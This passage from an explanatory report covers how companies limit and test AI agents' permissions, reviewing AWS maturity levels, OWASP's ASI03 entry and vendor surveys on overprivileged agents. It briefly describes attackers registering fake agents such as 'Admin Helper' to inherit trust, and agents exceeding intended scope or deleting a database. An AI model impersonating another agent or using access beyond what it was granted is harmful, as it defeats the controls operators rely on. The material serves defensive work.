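| An employee takes on Refund's role | AWS, because of the trust policy |
| An unregistered agent called "Admin Helper" asks Report for sales figures | Report's platform, before any of Report's code runs |

The last attempt comes from PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, which describes attackers who register fake agents under such names in order to inherit trust.

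The tester should send each request directly, using the agent's real credentials, without involving the model. If she asks Mail's model to issue a refund and it declines, she still doesn't know whether Mail's role would have blocked the request. She should also pair each request that should fail with a matching one that should succeed. Otherwise, a misspelt function name could produce an error for Mail and make the test appear to pass. If Refund can make the same call for an open case, the tester knows that the function exists and that Mail was refused because of its role. Finally, she should check that the log records each refusal under the right agent's name.

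Once someone has written these tests, repeating them after every policy change takes little effort. But a pass covers only the listed requests. Mail might still reach the payment system through a key in a file, or through another agent. The tests also can't catch misuse of permissions that an agent needs.

### AWS's maturity levels

AWS publishes five maturity levels for agents' identities and permissions, which a company can use to place itself. In shortened form:

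| Level | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| 1, Initial | Shared keys, broad permissions, no way to revoke access, no reviews |
| 2, Emerging | One role per agent, rotating credentials, separate logs for agents and humans, frequent drift |
| 3, Defined | Central management of agent identities, short-lived credentials with session policies, a ban on agents taking on human roles |
| 4, Proactive | Signed user context, permission boundaries, just-in-time access, near-real-time alerts when a policy changes |
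| 5, Optimized | Continuous checks of permissions against logs, automatic repairs, documented reviews, mock attacks on the identity controls |

The invented retailer doesn't fit a single level. Its session policies belong to level 3, and its permission boundary and Report's on-behalf-of tokens belong to level 4. But it has no alerts for policy changes, and the payment key on the engineer's laptop would put it at level 1. AWS gives no rule for grading such a mixture. A cautious approach is to grade each agent separately, at the lowest level that describes any part of its access.

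Some of the wording is also too vague to test. At level 2, a company has "initial least-privilege policies", and at level 5 it holds reviews as often as its risk profile requires, which could mean weekly or yearly. AWS sets no time limit for revocation at any level. Several rows name AWS products, so a company on another cloud has to work out the equivalents.

### OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse

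OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts. The third entry, ASI03, is identity and privilege abuse, which OWASP associates with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

Velida quotes the entry's guidelines and compares his own agent with each one. The guidelines include short-lived permissions for each task, separate memory and permissions for each session, a fresh authorisation check for each privileged step, and human approval for irreversible actions. Companies should also watch for agents that gain permissions through other agents, and revoke access automatically when an agent is idle or behaves abnormally.

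His comparison is useful because he reports what is missing. The agent has its own identity and can reach only one database account, but every session uses the same permissions there, and they remain in place until someone removes them, even when the agent is idle. A shared cache could also show one user's data to another. This does no harm yet because Velida is the only user, but at the retailer it could show the finance director's figures to the Lyon clerk.

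The guidelines cover more of an agent's behaviour than AWS's levels do, but they are no easier to score. As Velida quotes them, they include no time limit for "short-lived" and no definition of an anomaly. One guideline is to bind each token to a "signed intent" that includes its purpose, and to reject any use that doesn't match. For Refund, the purpose could be "pay what is owed on order 48213", which ordinary code can check. An open-ended purpose, such as the finance director's "compare the stores' results", is much harder to check. A company that wants to use ASI03 as a checklist should first turn each guideline into a test with a number, such as "access ends within 15 minutes of the last case".

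### What companies report doing

The best recent figures on practice come from vendors. 1Password, which sells tools for managing passwords and keys, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees online between 26 May and 3 June 2026 (Atwell, 2026, *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*). They worked at American firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half in software development.

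Forty percent of the developers said they give agents access that continues after the task ends. Among all respondents, 21% said their company had no formal approach to managing agents' access, and 71% reported gaps in knowing which agents use which credentials. Half of those who called their company's approach "highly secure" reported the same gaps. One network administrator described an outage that took a long time to trace because the company had almost no audit trail for non-human accounts.

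Respondents also disagreed about who answers for an agent in practice. 24% said the head of the team or department, 19% the person using the agent, 17% company leadership, 13% the security team and 5% the agent itself. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 1Password's Jason Meller argues that whoever authorised the access is responsible. This fits the retailer's process, in which the sponsor signs each review. 1Password has a commercial interest in this view, since it is building a product that records who authorised each credential.

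Some of the survey's other results are weaker. Atwell writes that agents reach unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and about twice as much data as anyone approved. But the survey counted employees rather than organisations, so some respondents may work for the same company, and most admit they can't see what agents use. Another 27% figure is for respondents who reported a security incident from overprivileged "non-human identities", a term that includes ordinary programs with API keys, so nobody knows how many of those incidents involved an agent.

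Identity breaches are also common without agents. Security Management reports that 71% of organisations had at least one identity-related breach in 12 months, according to a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders by the security company Sophos. Weak management of human identities was involved in more than 60% of the root causes.

### Broad access and incidents

Teleport (2026), which sells identity software for computer infrastructure, commissioned interviews with 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders in December 2025. The incident rate was 76% at organisations with over-privileged AI systems and 17% at those that limited AI to the privileges each task needed.

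Teleport's survey can't support the conclusion in the company's own summary, *2026 Research* (Pitts, 2026), that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". Across the whole sample, 35% of respondents had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% only suspected one. Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure also included chat-based operations and incident detection as well as agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

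The sample is small but probably large enough to rule out chance. If everyone fell into one of the two groups, the overall rate of 59% implies that about 59 respondents had narrow access, and about 10 of those reported an incident. The two groups may also differ in other ways, which is a more serious problem. Companies that use AI heavily are likely to give it more access, and they also have more opportunities for something to go wrong.

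An invented sample of 200 companies shows how far this alone could go. Heavy users of AI have an 80% incident rate and light users 10%, whatever access they grant:

| | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 130 companies, 104 with incidents | 10 companies, 8 with incidents |
| Light use | 10 companies, 1 with an incident | 50 companies, 5 with incidents |
| Total | 140 companies, 105 with incidents (75%) | 60 companies, 13 with incidents (22%) |

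The totals look much like Teleport's, although access has no effect at all in this sample.

Incidents may also influence how respondents describe an agent's access. A security chief whose agent has just deleted a database is more likely to call its access excessive than one whose equally powerful agent has caused no trouble.

In Teleport's data, organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the rest. Confidence itself is unlikely to explain the difference. Pitts suggests that confident companies have deployed more complex systems, and complexity could also explain part of the gap between broad and narrow access.

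Narrow access very likely prevents some harm, since an agent whose role lacks `refunds:create` can't issue a refund. To measure how much, researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after they narrowed their agents' roles, and count incidents per task. A company could also run identical agents under broad and narrow roles in a test environment, expose both to the same planted attacks, and compare the damage.
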